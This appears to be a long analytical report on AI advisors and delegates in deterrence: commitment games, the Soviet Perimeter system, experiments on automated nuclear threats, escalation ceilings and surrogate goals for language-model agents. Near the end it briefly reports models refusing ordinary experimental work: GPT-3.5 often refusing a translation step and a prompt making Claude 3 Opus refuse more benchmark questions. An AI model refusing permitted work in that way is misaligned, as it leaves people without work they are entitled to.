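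This argument has a gap that matters for deterrence. Peace is already a Nash equilibrium of the two-move game, but it rests on a threat the defender wouldn't carry out. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, showed that appointing a delegate can sometimes produce such an outcome even if the contract is secret, as long as the rival can see that there is a delegate.

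In Koçkesen and Ok's example, one player offers another either $1 or $5 out of $6. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Without a delegate, the first player offers $1 and the second accepts. But the second player can hire a delegate on either a tough contract, which rewards refusing $1 and accepting $5, or a weak contract, which rewards accepting any offer. The first player knows there is a delegate but not which contract was signed, and will offer $5 if they think there is more than an 80% chance that it is tough. Koçkesen and Ok argue that the first player should think so, because nobody would pay a delegate to accept an offer they could have accepted themselves.

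Secret instructions may not be good enough, even though the equivalent requirement in the two-move game is only 40%. An opponent that learns of an AI delegate can't conclude that its owners must have made it tough, because governments have many other reasons to use AI, such as its speed and the amount of information it can process. Koçkesen and Ok also assume that the owner can't renegotiate the contract once the game starts. That is reasonable for some contracts with people, but an AI's owner may be able to change its instructions in seconds without anyone outside noticing.

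Spies can help the opponent learn the instructions, but even very good spies may not make the commitment secure. Suppose the defender can install either a tough delegate, which always retaliates, or a soft one, which always concedes. The tough delegate might respond to a false alarm, and the defender counts this risk as a loss of 0.1 even in peacetime. The challenger's spies identify the delegate correctly 99% of the time.

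If the challenger is certain that the defender always installs the tough delegate, it will treat any report of a soft one as a mistake and not challenge. But the defender can then gain 0.1 by secretly installing the soft one. The challenger can foresee this, so its certainty is unjustified. Bagwell (1995) proved a similar result in *Commitment and observability in games*: even slight noise in what the second player observes eliminates the advantage of committing first.

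Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that this result depends on neither side randomising. The example has another equilibrium, in which the defender installs the tough delegate 98.5% of the time. The challenger always holds back if its spies report a tough delegate, and attacks 1.7% of the time if they report a soft one. The defender loses only about 0.1 on average, which is almost as good as perfect commitment. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, calculated that Bagwell's example has an equilibrium with a high probability of commitment as long as the signal is accurate at least 75% of the time.

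Noise also seems to affect real people less than the theory predicts. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment with four versions of a game like Bagwell's, each with a different signal quality. Experienced players did not behave as he predicted.

An opponent may also decide that checking which delegate the defender uses isn't worth the expense. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, a small cost of observing the first player's move makes commitment worthless. If the challenger is sure of what its spies will find, it won't pay them to look, and the defender can switch to the soft delegate. Commitment regains its value if the players are not perfectly rational. Military intelligence services look at almost everything they can, so this problem is unlikely to be decisive. But because software is easy to change, an opponent would have to keep checking,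 and a defender that wants its delegate to deter attacks has good reason to keep the cost of checking low.

### When the opponent can ask the same model

A government that buys a commercial AI model as its advisor may have the reverse problem, because its opponent can learn too much. The opponent may be able to buy access to the same model, describe the attack it is planning and ask what the defender should do. If the model never recommends retaliation in 300 independent trials, the opponent can be about 95% confident that the model recommends it less than 1% of the time in response to that question. The opponent can also vary the plan until it finds a version that the model rates as mild.

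However, the opponent has tested only the version it can buy. The government's copy may have different instructions, classified intelligence or additional training. The opponent also doesn't know how often leaders follow the advice.

Suppose the opponent thinks leaders follow the advisor 60% of the time and would otherwise retaliate with a probability of 70%. If the government's copy is as restrained as the public one, the chance of retaliation is 28%, which is too low to deter an attack. But if the opponent sees only an even chance that the two copies behave alike, and thinks leaders would retaliate 70% of the time if they differ, its overall estimate rises to 49%, which is enough to deter. So a government could protect its deterrent by disclosing that it has customised its advisor, without revealing how. This works best if the claim is true, because people who worked on the system may reveal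 a false one.

An opponent may also trust its copy too much. A Hudson Institute commentary warns that American threats may deter less if planners in Beijing or Pyongyang believe AI can predict what the United States will do. Bluffing would become harder, and convincing an opponent of a real threat might too. The commentary cites a December 2023 Chinese research paper that describes the Chinese military experimenting with commercial language models to outwit opposing forces.

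An opponent with a copy of the advisor can at best predict its advice, which leaders may not follow. Under attack, they may be angry, ashamed or unwilling to listen to a machine. An opponent that sees the model recommend conceding 300 times could attack and find itself at war with a government that ignored the recommendation. The leaders' willingness to ignore the advice would then have made war more likely, though it would have deterred the attack if the opponent had known about it.

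### The Soviet Perimeter system

An automatic launcher is supposed to remove both the leaders' discretion and the machine's. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system was only nearly automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz's *Delegating Destruction* reports that someone had to activate it before it looked for nuclear explosions with radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors. According to the paper, it then gave launch authority to an official in a protected bunker only if its communications link to the Soviet leadership was dead.

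Perimeter was therefore automatic only until the decision passed to a human delegate. A post from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes him as a single man with a launch button. An opponent that knew this would still have had to guess whether he would press it.

Perimeter may have been meant partly to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. Thompson (2009) interviewed the former Soviet colonel Valery Yarynich about the system for *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*. A passage from the article, reproduced in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, attributes to Yarynich and another source, Zheleznyakov, the view that Perimeter was there to stop overeager leaders from launching too soon. A leader warned of incoming missiles might launch at once for fear of losing the chance. If a reserve system offers a 90% chance of retaliating later, the leader loses most of that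 reason to launch and can wait to see whether the warning is false.

This benefit doesn't require the enemy to know about the system, whereas deterrence does. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* describes Perimeter as a closely guarded secret that experts began to write about only in the early 1990s. When Thompson told the former CIA director James Woolsey about it, Woolsey replied that he hoped to God the Soviets had been more sensible than that. If American leaders knew as little as this reply suggests, Perimeter can't have added much to their fear of retaliation, though it could still have made Soviet leaders more patient.

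Outsiders are still unsure how automatic Russia's Dead Hand system is. In September 2026, Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* and two other outlets reported that Russia had upgraded a command bunker in the Urals. Podvig (2026) replied in *Is the Dead Hand back?* that Russia had not reactivated the system because it had never switched it off. He sees no sign that the upgrade changed the basic principles of Russian command and control, and he considers a command system that can survive an attack a normal part of having nuclear forces.

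But Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, reports that one of Perimeter's developers says modernisation has made the final human decision unnecessary once someone has activated the system in the relevant mode. One developer's statement is weak evidence about a secret system, though procurement documents for a bunker may not reveal much about the system's software either. Western governments presumably know more, but they too may have to estimate the probability that a human still makes the final choice.

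### Would an automatic threat be more convincing?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people take a nuclear threat more seriously if a machine would carry it out. They argue that a computer doesn't factor in how disastrous a nuclear war would be unless someone has programmed it to. Activating one could therefore commit leaders more firmly than a promise, which a human still has to decide to keep.

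They asked British participants to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and in the automated version the system was on.

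Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. They also said whether Britain should join NATO in crossing it. The first public study stated that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The later ones left this out because a real automatic system might allow someone to override it.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
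|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Threats shown to each participant | one | one | both, in random order |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | higher with automation | about 39% either way |
| Support for crossing the line | lower with automation | slightly lower, not statistically significant | about 9 points lower with automation |

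In the first study, 20% of participants strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when the decision was Putin's. Even so, between 42% and 47% supported crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz think this was partly because of Britain's obligation to defend Estonia and partly because some participants thought Russia was bluffing.

Puzzlingly, automation made MPs more willing to back down without making them think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated system, and so more worried about the worst case. Or MPs may have thought that giving in to an unprecedented machine would be easier to explain to voters. Both explanations are plausible but untested in the study. With only 117 participants, the nine-point difference could also be partly due to chance.

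The MPs probably didn't mean their estimates as literal probabilities. Someone who believed there was a 39% chance of a nuclear strike, and still wanted to cross the line, would have to think the strike less than about 2.6 times as bad as abandoning Estonia, and few MPs would say that. An MP who gave a typical answer of 39% may have been expressing serious concern more than giving a figure they would use to calculate expected losses.

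The first study also found that automation raised the perceived chance of an accidental nuclear strike by over 13 percentage points, even if NATO never crossed the line. MPs saw no significant difference. Accident risk matters because a threat deters only if complying is safer than defying it. In the nuclear version of the earlier game, a 13-point increase in the chance of war after complying raises the retaliation threshold by about 12.5 points, which cancels the 12.3-point increase in credibility.

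Under the simple model, the public therefore has no extra reason to back down, yet people became more willing to. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents may itself encourage people to back down. Backing down would be reasonable if they expected Russia to switch the system off afterwards, but the scenario included no such promise.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the research, compared both threats with a vaguer one. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible and more effective than vague ones, whether or not they were automated. The automated threat also made the public see Russia as more dangerous and increased support for military spending compared with the vague threat, but it had no significant effect on either compared with Putin's explicit threat. Some of the power of an automated threat may therefore come from stating clearly what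 will happen.

The experiments also tested automation under unusually favorable conditions. Participants knew the system was on because this was part of the scenario. A real government would have to convince opponents, perhaps by demonstrating the system or making public and private statements about it. Khrushchev's claim that Soviet rockets would fly automatically shows how easy such statements are to make. Leaders might also be reluctant to activate a real system, and opponents would know that. Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that governments have only a limited incentive to automate, since automation had no effect on credibility among MPs.

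*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) contrasts Perimeter, which was meant to guarantee retaliation after a nuclear attack, with the launcher in the paper's scenario, which protects an invasion. It also mentions Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who want the United States to build a system like Perimeter to deter a strike on Washington.

The two designs also differ in how easily they could start a war by mistake. Perimeter waited for evidence of nuclear explosions, while the imaginary Russian system would respond to a warning. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report to be an error and didn't pass it on. A launcher that acted directly on such warnings would have left no one to make that judgment. In the nuclear crisis, the defender would accept at most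 a 6.25% risk of war to avoid conceding, so even a launcher that deterred every attack wouldn't be worth using if its chance of starting a war by mistake were higher than that.

A harm-averse AI would be poorly suited to an automatic launcher. Schwartz and Horowitz's argument depends on the machine launching regardless of the consequences, but developers of a harm-averse AI have tried to make it take them into account. If it could refuse to launch, the opponent would again be facing a delegate and would have to guess its preferences. A government that wanted its threat to be automatic would therefore do better with simple, ordinary code. That code would also carry out the threat after a false alarm.

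## Deterring with a limit on escalation: denial, assurance and measured reply

A government that makes attacking less attractive can rely on a weaker threat. It can do this by building defences that are likely to defeat an attack and by making peace safer for an opponent that holds back. An advisor averse to escalation should have little trouble recommending either.

### Making attacks fail

In *Deterrence and Defense*, Snyder (1961) tried to connect deterrence, which works on an enemy's intentions, with defence, which works on what the enemy can do. Strategists had tended to treat the two separately. Deterrence by denial uses defence to persuade an enemy that its attack would fail. Deterrence by punishment leaves the attack feasible but threatens retaliation afterwards.

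Suppose half of all attacks in the two-move game fail, and a failed attack costs the challenger 2. An unpunished attack is then worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 on average, down from 4. If retaliation still leaves the challenger at −6, attacking is worth

(1 − *p*) − 6*p* = 1 − 7*p*

and the retaliation threshold falls from 40% to 1/7, about 14%. If more than two thirds of attacks fail, an attack loses the challenger more than it gains even if nobody retaliates.

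| Share of attacks that fail | Average value of an unpunished attack | Retaliation threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 40% |
| 25% | 2.5 | 29% |
| 50% | 1 | 14% |
| 60% | 0.4 | 6% |
| Two thirds | 0 | 0% |

With defences that stop 62% of attacks, even the earlier advisor that recommends retaliation only 5% of the time would be enough.

Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, draws on Snyder to compare deterrence by punishment with deterrence by denial. Punishment threatens enormous damage, but an attacker can doubt that it will come. The attacker can be fairly sure of meeting resistance under denial, which threatens less damage but has consequences that are easier to estimate. Defenders can also show their defences in exercises, which is easier than conveying a willingness to punish, according to *Beyond deterrence* (2023).

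Mazarr (2021), in *Understanding Deterrence*, reports that most classic studies judge denial more reliable than punishment. One reason is that forces stationed in an attacker's path show how much the defender values the territory. Denial has a further advantage for an AI advisor: it can recommend defences in peacetime, when they harm nobody, so its owners don't have to wonder whether it would recommend revenge.

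Denial depends heavily on what a failed attack costs the challenger. *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs* argues that costs matter in denial as well as in punishment, and the game supports this. If a failed attack cost the challenger nothing, an attack would still be worth 0.4 even against defences that stopped 90% of attacks. This is a problem with cyberattacks, which may cost very little when they fail. A bigger prize also requires better defences. If the prize is worth 8, four in five attacks have to fail before the defender can do without retaliation. No state can yet reliably stop a large nuclear attack, so denial is mainly useful at lower levels of escalation.

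Yamashita explains that Snyder thought defences could also strengthen the threat of punishment (a complementary effect) or weaken it (a depreciatory effect). American troops on a European border, for instance, could act as a tripwire, making a wider American response more believable. But an opponent might also take heavy spending on local defence as a sign that a government doubts its own nuclear threat. In the example, the defences lower the threshold by 26 percentage points, so they help unless they lower the perceived chance of retaliation by more than that.

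### When defences look threatening

Opponents often can't tell what a weapon is for. RAND's *Deterring Russia and Iran* advises that the ability to quickly send reinforcements signals denial, while extra strike forces signal punishment. But troops that can rush to defend a border can usually also cross it.

Missile defence is the hardest case. A shield too weak to stop a full nuclear attack might still stop the few missiles that an opponent had left after being struck first. The opponent may therefore see the shield as preparation for a first strike. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences by treaty in 1972, partly for this reason. An advisor that classed every defensive system as harmless would miss this problem. Missile defence comes up again in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which a later section covers.

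Mazarr finds that a desperate sense of having to act leads states to attack as often as opportunism does. Stronger defences don't reassure a desperate state, which also has to believe that it will be safe if it doesn't attack.

### Assurance

An assurance is a believable promise that an opponent who complies will not be punished anyway. As in the madman example, let *s* be the chance that the challenger is punished even if it holds back. Staying at home is then worth −6*s*, and the challenger prefers it only if

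4 − 10*p* < −6*s*, or *p* > 0.4 + 0.6*s*

If *s* is 25%, the threshold rises from 40% to 55%. If the challenger is certain to be punished either way, no threat can deter it.

The same reasoning shows when a shield defeats its own purpose. If half of attacks fail, the threshold is 1/7 + 6*s*/7, where *s* is the chance, in the challenger's view, of being attacked anyway. If the shield raises *s* to 30%, the threshold is back at 40% and the defender has gained nothing.

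Restraint therefore makes a threat more effective when shown to an opponent that complies, and less effective when shown to one that attacks. Suppose leaders acting alone would retaliate after 45% of attacks, and the challenger sees a 20% chance that they would strike it unprovoked. They then get an advisor whose recommendations they follow half the time, and the challenger knows all this.

| Advisor | Chance of retaliation | Chance of an unprovoked strike | Threshold | Result |
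|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 20% | 52% | Attack |
| Never recommends force | 22.5% | 10% | 46% | Attack |
| Recommends force only in reply, and always then | 72.5% | 10% | 46% | No attack |

The advisors in the middle and last rows are equally reassuring, but only the last one deters. A developer who trains a model to avoid force in general is likely to get the middle one.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a state can be reassuring without weakening its threats. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, asked 1,028 Americans to imagine advising their government in a crisis in 2025. In the scenario, China threatens to put pressure on American forces in the region unless the United States recognises China's claim to islands administered by Japan. Some participants read that China had the stronger forces there, others that the United States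 did. Some also read that China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam, and others that it had later pressed Vietnam for more.

Participants who read that China had kept its deal were about 13% less willing to resist. They rated China about a third of a point less likely, on a five-point scale, to cause trouble after an American concession, but no less likely to carry out its threat after a refusal. Military superiority made China's threat more credible and its assurance less credible, though the effect on the assurance was about half as large.

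The participants were members of the public reading a short scenario, and government officials might react differently. The scenario also concerns compellence rather than deterrence. And China benefited from showing restraint towards a country that had made a deal with it, so the experiment is not evidence that a reputation for tolerating attacks is harmless.

Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, is less optimistic about combining threats with assurances. He describes an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps that make a threat credible also make the target doubt that it can escape punishment by complying. American threats have succeeded only 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on the estimate. Pauly thinks weak assurances explain much of this failure. American national security strategies published since 1987 contain, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

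He bases the argument on efforts to stop nuclear programmes in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein concluded that nothing Iraq did would end the sanctions. He told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, and stopped cooperating. Saddam's *s* in the formula was close to 1.

Libya shows how a coercer can lower *s*. In 2003, American and British officials kept potential spoilers out of the talks and showed the Libyans how much they already knew, so that admitting more would not bring new demands. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his weapons programmes. Eight years later, American and British air power helped to overthrow him. Iran still accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, so a broken assurance doesn't make all later ones worthless. But North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their weapons.

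Pauly also emphasises President Kennedy's 1962 pledge not to invade Cuba. Soviet archives indicate that Khrushchev was preparing to accept Kennedy's terms, including the pledge, before he learned that the Americans would also remove their missiles from Turkey. This suggests that the usual story of nerve and brinkmanship leaves out the importance of Kennedy's assurance.

How much the dilemma matters depends on the size of the two effects. In the two-move game, a step that adds 10 percentage points to the perceived chance of retaliation still helps if it adds less than about 17 points to *s*. Deterrence also has an advantage over compellence in Pauly's cases, because a state that has not yet harmed its opponent only has to keep doing what it is doing.

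Kydd and McManus (2017), in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, argue that assurances are necessary only when there would be a war without them. This can happen when neither side values a compromise enough, or when power is shifting. Czechoslovakia faced the second problem in 1938, because giving the Sudetenland to Germany also meant giving up its border fortifications. Hitler said he had no further territorial demands in Europe, but took Prague six months later. Kydd and McManus assume that leaders suffer audience costs for breaking public assurances, but those costs did little to constrain Hitler.

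An AI advisor could check that every threat it drafts includes a specific demand and a way for the opponent to avoid punishment. Developers could also let outsiders test whether it ever recommends an unprovoked attack. Such a test has the same limits as an opponent's own tests of a commercial copy.

Leaders also need time to call off the punishment. In 1940, a German commander threatened to bomb Rotterdam and had aircraft prepared to make the threat credible. The city surrendered, but his order to stop the raid reached the air base too late, and the bombers dropped sixty tons of explosives. Lonergan warns that AI could make this problem worse. Autonomy and speed may make a threat more believable, but they undermine reassurance if nobody can halt the punishment in time. This is a good reason to keep the AI as an advisor rather than a delegate.

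### A ceiling that moves with the opponent

Assurance covers an opponent that holds back. Leaders also need a rule for one that doesn't, and a response ceiling can permit a reply while limiting its size. An owner might write it like this:

- The advisor places the opponent's last confirmed action on the escalation ladder.
- It may recommend any reply up to that rung, but none above it.
- If the opponent steps down, the ceiling comes down too.
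- If an action could belong on either of two rungs, the advisor uses the lower one.

This ceiling would reassure an opponent that a small incident won't lead straight to a large war. Its main weakness is that a matching reply can be too mild to deter, as in the earlier example, where the reply left the challenger at −2 and the threshold rose to 67%. Denial can make up for this. If half of attacks fail, an unpunished attack is worth only 1, and the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. A state with good defences can therefore deter with a milder reply.

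Accidents are a bigger problem if both sides treat the ceiling as a requirement to match the other's last step. Suppose two states do this, and on day 1 a ship from state A fires by mistake, which is an action on rung 3.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 3 (accident) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| State B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The exchange never ends, even though neither state ever exceeds the other's last step. Tit-for-tat did well in Axelrod's tournaments, but two copies of it have the same flaw when one makes a mistake. Bias makes the problem worse. If each side judges the other's actions to be 10% more severe than they are, and matches what it thinks it saw, an exchange that begins at level 3 reaches nearly 8 after ten replies, and both sides would believe they had kept to their ceilings.

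The rule permits matching an attack but doesn't require it, so the advisor can sometimes recommend letting an incident pass. If both sides let 10% of incidents pass, an accident leads to nine retaliations on average. At 30%, it leads to about 2.3. But the same leniency benefits an opponent that attacks on purpose. If deterrence requires a 67% chance of retaliation, the defender can let at most a third of attacks pass. With defences that stop half of attacks, it can let up to two thirds pass, and an accident then leads to only 0.5 retaliations on average. The choice has to be hard to predict, because an opponent that knows which incident will go unanswered can time its attack accordingly.

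A defender can also reply at a lower level each time. If state A answers each action one rung lower, while state B keeps matching exactly, the accident produces replies on rungs 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and then the exchange ends. Only one side has to do this. But A never answers an action on the lowest rung, so B can harass it there with impunity.

The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a related way out of a lasting confrontation in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side announces a small concession in advance, carries it out on schedule whether or not the other side has promised anything, and invites a similar step in return. If the other side responds, the next concession can be larger. Throughout, the first side keeps enough strength to retaliate and answers any attempt to exploit its concessions.

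Suppose two states are stuck on rung 5. If one steps down to 4 and the other matches it, they can reach the bottom in five rounds. If the other stays on 5, the ceiling still allows the first to go back up. Stepping down puts the first state at risk of a one-rung disadvantage for one round, a fairly small risk for finding out whether the opponent wants to stop.

President Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. A treaty banning such tests followed within two months. But negotiations had been going on for years, so the treaty doesn't prove that Osgood's method works.

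### Going one step higher

The most serious objection to a fixed limit on escalation comes from Kahn's idea of escalation dominance. War on the Rocks describes it as a position so superior, over a range of rungs on the escalation ladder, that the rival always sees further escalation as a losing bet. An opponent that knows the advisor's limit doesn't need such superiority. If the advisor may never recommend anything above rung 6, the opponent can go to rung 7 and expect no equal reply.

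A ceiling that matches the opponent's level of escalation avoids this, but it lets the opponent choose that level. A challenger strong enough to keep 1 of its original 4 after conventional retaliation will start a conventional war, and the defender can't threaten to go higher. NATO was in roughly this position during the Cold War. Its conventional forces in Europe were much weaker than the Soviet Union's, so it relied most on the threat that the United States would use nuclear weapons first, which a matching rule would have forbidden.

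One answer is to improve defences on the vulnerable rung. In this example, the reply takes 3 from the challenger. If the reply is certain and does this whether or not the attack succeeds, the defender only has to stop more than one attack in six. That sounds achievable, but the opponent can look for another weak rung, and few states can afford to be strong on all of them.

The defender might also rely on the danger of escalation. A challenger that expects to gain only 1 should hold back if a conventional war carries more than about a 1% risk of a nuclear war in which it loses 96. The New York Review of Books quotes Kahn's description of escalation as a "competition in risk-taking". But Kahn also thought that nuclear annihilation was unlikely to happen by accident, and that nations were more likely to escalate to it by choice. The risk may be too small to deter if he was right, and if he was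 wrong, the defender is relying on the danger its cautious advisor is supposed to reduce. Accidents also occur in the simulated nuclear crises described in a later section.

Arms Control Wonk (2009) criticises the Cold War literature on escalation for relying on rational choice, which could be rare once somebody had used a nuclear weapon. This criticism weakens Kahn's objection, because an opponent can't be sure of dominating a fight that neither side controls. It weakens the case for a limit on escalation just as much, since a limit works only if both sides can still tell how far the conflict has escalated.

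The most promising answer is to apply the limit on escalation to the advisor and leave decisions above that limit to humans. An opponent that escalates past the limit, or attacks where the defender is weak, then has to guess how the defender's leaders will respond. NATO could have used such an advisor for border incidents without giving up its nuclear threat.

Above the ceiling, the rule should require the advisor to stay silent rather than recommend holding back. In a nuclear crisis, as the previous section showed, leaders who would retaliate only 5% of the time lose their deterrent if they follow a dovish advisor more than 20% of the time. An advisor that makes no recommendation leaves the 5% unchanged. The silence also has to be automatic, because leaders might otherwise take it as a hint.

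The advisor could still forecast the consequences of each option, but a model trained to avoid harm might present them in a way that favours conceding. Developers would have to test its forecasts for this bias separately from its recommendations.

Under this arrangement, leaders who had followed an advisor through every earlier stage of escalation would have to make the most dangerous decision without its recommendation, probably in a hurry. An opponent may expect them to freeze. Governments could rehearse this handover from advisor to leaders in exercises that opponents can see, much as they display their defences. They would also have to make clear that they were practising a reply, since an opponent could mistake the rehearsal for preparation to strike first.

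## Surrogate goals: drawing threats toward something harmless

Ceilings and assurances make it less likely that anyone carries out a threat, while a surrogate goal is meant to limit the damage if someone does. It is an added goal that draws threats away from what the principal (the person or government an AI works for) really cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the researcher Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post.

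Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes a hypothetical woman who fears death threats and makes herself care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. A blackmailer could then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her, and if she refused to pay, the worst outcome would be that the sphere was made.

### Burning $100

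Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give a more ordinary example in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Alice tells Bob that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has handed the decision to an AI agent and instructs it to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent gives in, she still gets the market. If it refuses and she carries out her threat, she still loses $100, but Bob's business is unharmed.

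Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $300, the advertisements would cost him $500, and his agent gives in to 40% of such threats. If Alice always carries out a threat that fails, Bob loses 0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 500 = $420 on average. Once she switches to burning money, he loses only 0.4 × 300 = $120 on average. He leaves the market just as often, so a surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion.

Bob could instead commit his agent to refusing every threat, which would protect him better if Alice believed it. But this would take away her leverage, and Baumann worries that threateners would punish such commitments to discourage them. They would target what Bob really cares about. A surrogate goal leaves Alice no worse off, so it gives her no reason to punish him.

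It also gives her no reason to switch, since the two threats are equally useful to her. To give her one, Bob could make the agent slightly less willing to give in to the advertising threat. But he shouldn't make burning money a much better way to extort him, because he would then receive more threats. The agent must also ignore burning money when nobody is using it as a threat. For example, Oesterheld and colleagues don't want it to waste resources campaigning against art installations that burn banknotes.

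### Safe Pareto improvements

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) call a change to a game a safe Pareto improvement if every player is certain to do at least as well as they would have without it. The players don't need to know how their delegates would have played.

In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert with oil. Each appoints a delegate to decide whether to demand it. By default the delegates can send armies, and there is a war if both demand the desert. The countries could instead tell their delegates to raise no army and to treat a clash of demands as being as bad as war. In the table, Aliceland's payoff comes first.

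| | With armies | Without armies: what the delegates count | Without armies: what the countries get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates see the same numbers in both games, so they have the same reasons to insist or give way. A country whose delegate would have won the desert still wins it, and the only change is that a clash no longer hurts anyone. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each delegate demands the desert a quarter of the time, so they clash one time in sixteen. Removing the armies then raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1, but the countries gain whatever the chance of a clash.

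This relies on the delegates playing two games the same way when the games have the same structure, which is plausible for software that maximises a score but less so for a human delegate who knows that a clash would be harmless.

Each country also has to make its instruction conditional on the other's. If Aliceland disarmed alone, Bobbesia could invade, leaving Aliceland with −5 and Bobbesia with 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the instructions are public and binding, but making them so would be most of the difficulty between real rivals.

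A government that knows a clash will be harmless may also choose a more aggressive delegate. An April 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. The Center expects the other side to take part only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands. According to the agenda, *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) identifies conditions under which each side would choose to join such a scheme and nobody would end up worse off than by conceding completely. One condition is that neither side expects non-participants to bargain harder against participants.

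### Can language models adopt a surrogate goal?

Oesterheld and colleagues tested this with 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the model's user. GPT-4 drafted the scenarios, and people reviewed each one twice. In one scenario, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In one version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours, and in another it threatens to burn the money that spreading them would cost. Every scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. A model with the surrogate goal should respond to the threat to burn money as it would to the threat of rumours, but ignore the pizza threat.

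In early trials, some models seemed never to give in to threats, which would have made the two responses match trivially. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The researchers therefore wrote a longer prompt explaining which threats deserve a concession. They then compared four ways of adding the surrogate goal:

- Prompting: one prompt explains the idea and tells the model to treat $1,000 burned as a threat exactly like $1,000 spent on harming the user.
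- Fine-tuning: the researchers trained GPT-3.5 further, mainly on burning threats paired with responses to the matching ordinary threats. They used 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.
- Three-step scaffolding: a program asks the model whether the scenario contains a burning threat, has it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asks for a response. Each request starts a new conversation.
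- Scaffolding with a fine-tuned translation step: the procedure is the same, but a copy of GPT-3.5 trained on 71 scenarios does the rewriting.

The separate conversations matter because a model may be less likely to give in if its context shows that the threat is harmless. In the last step of the scaffolding, the model receives only an ordinary threat.

To measure how well the responses matched, the researchers collected 20 responses to each threat and recorded how often the model gave in. They compared the original model's rate for the ordinary threat with the modified model's rate for the burning threat, squared the difference and averaged it over the scenarios. If the original model gave in 25% of the time and the modified model 45%, that scenario would score 0.2² = 0.04. With only 20 responses per threat, chance alone would produce an average score of 0.025 if both true rates were 50%,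 the same score as a real gap of about 16 percentage points. The researchers subtracted an estimate of this noise, so a very good method can score slightly below zero.

They also tested whether the surrogate goal affected behaviour when there was no threat, using 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for some other reason. The last column gives the approximate change in how often models acted to save the money.

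| Method | Match between responses to burning and ordinary threats | Change when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three-step scaffolding | Close second | At most 1–5 points, depending on the model |
| Prompting, with written reasoning | Much worse | A little over 5 points |
| Prompting, without written reasoning | Much worse | Over 10 points |

Scaffolding beat simple prompting with or without the fine-tuned translation step. However, GPT-3.5 often refused to do the translation, which weakens the comparison by leaving usable responses for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The simple prompt also changed how models responded to ordinary threats, which the other methods barely did. It made Claude 3 Opus much worse on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions, but didn't affect GPT-4. Fine-tuning and scaffolding had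 little or no effect on those tests. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because it has the fewest side effects.

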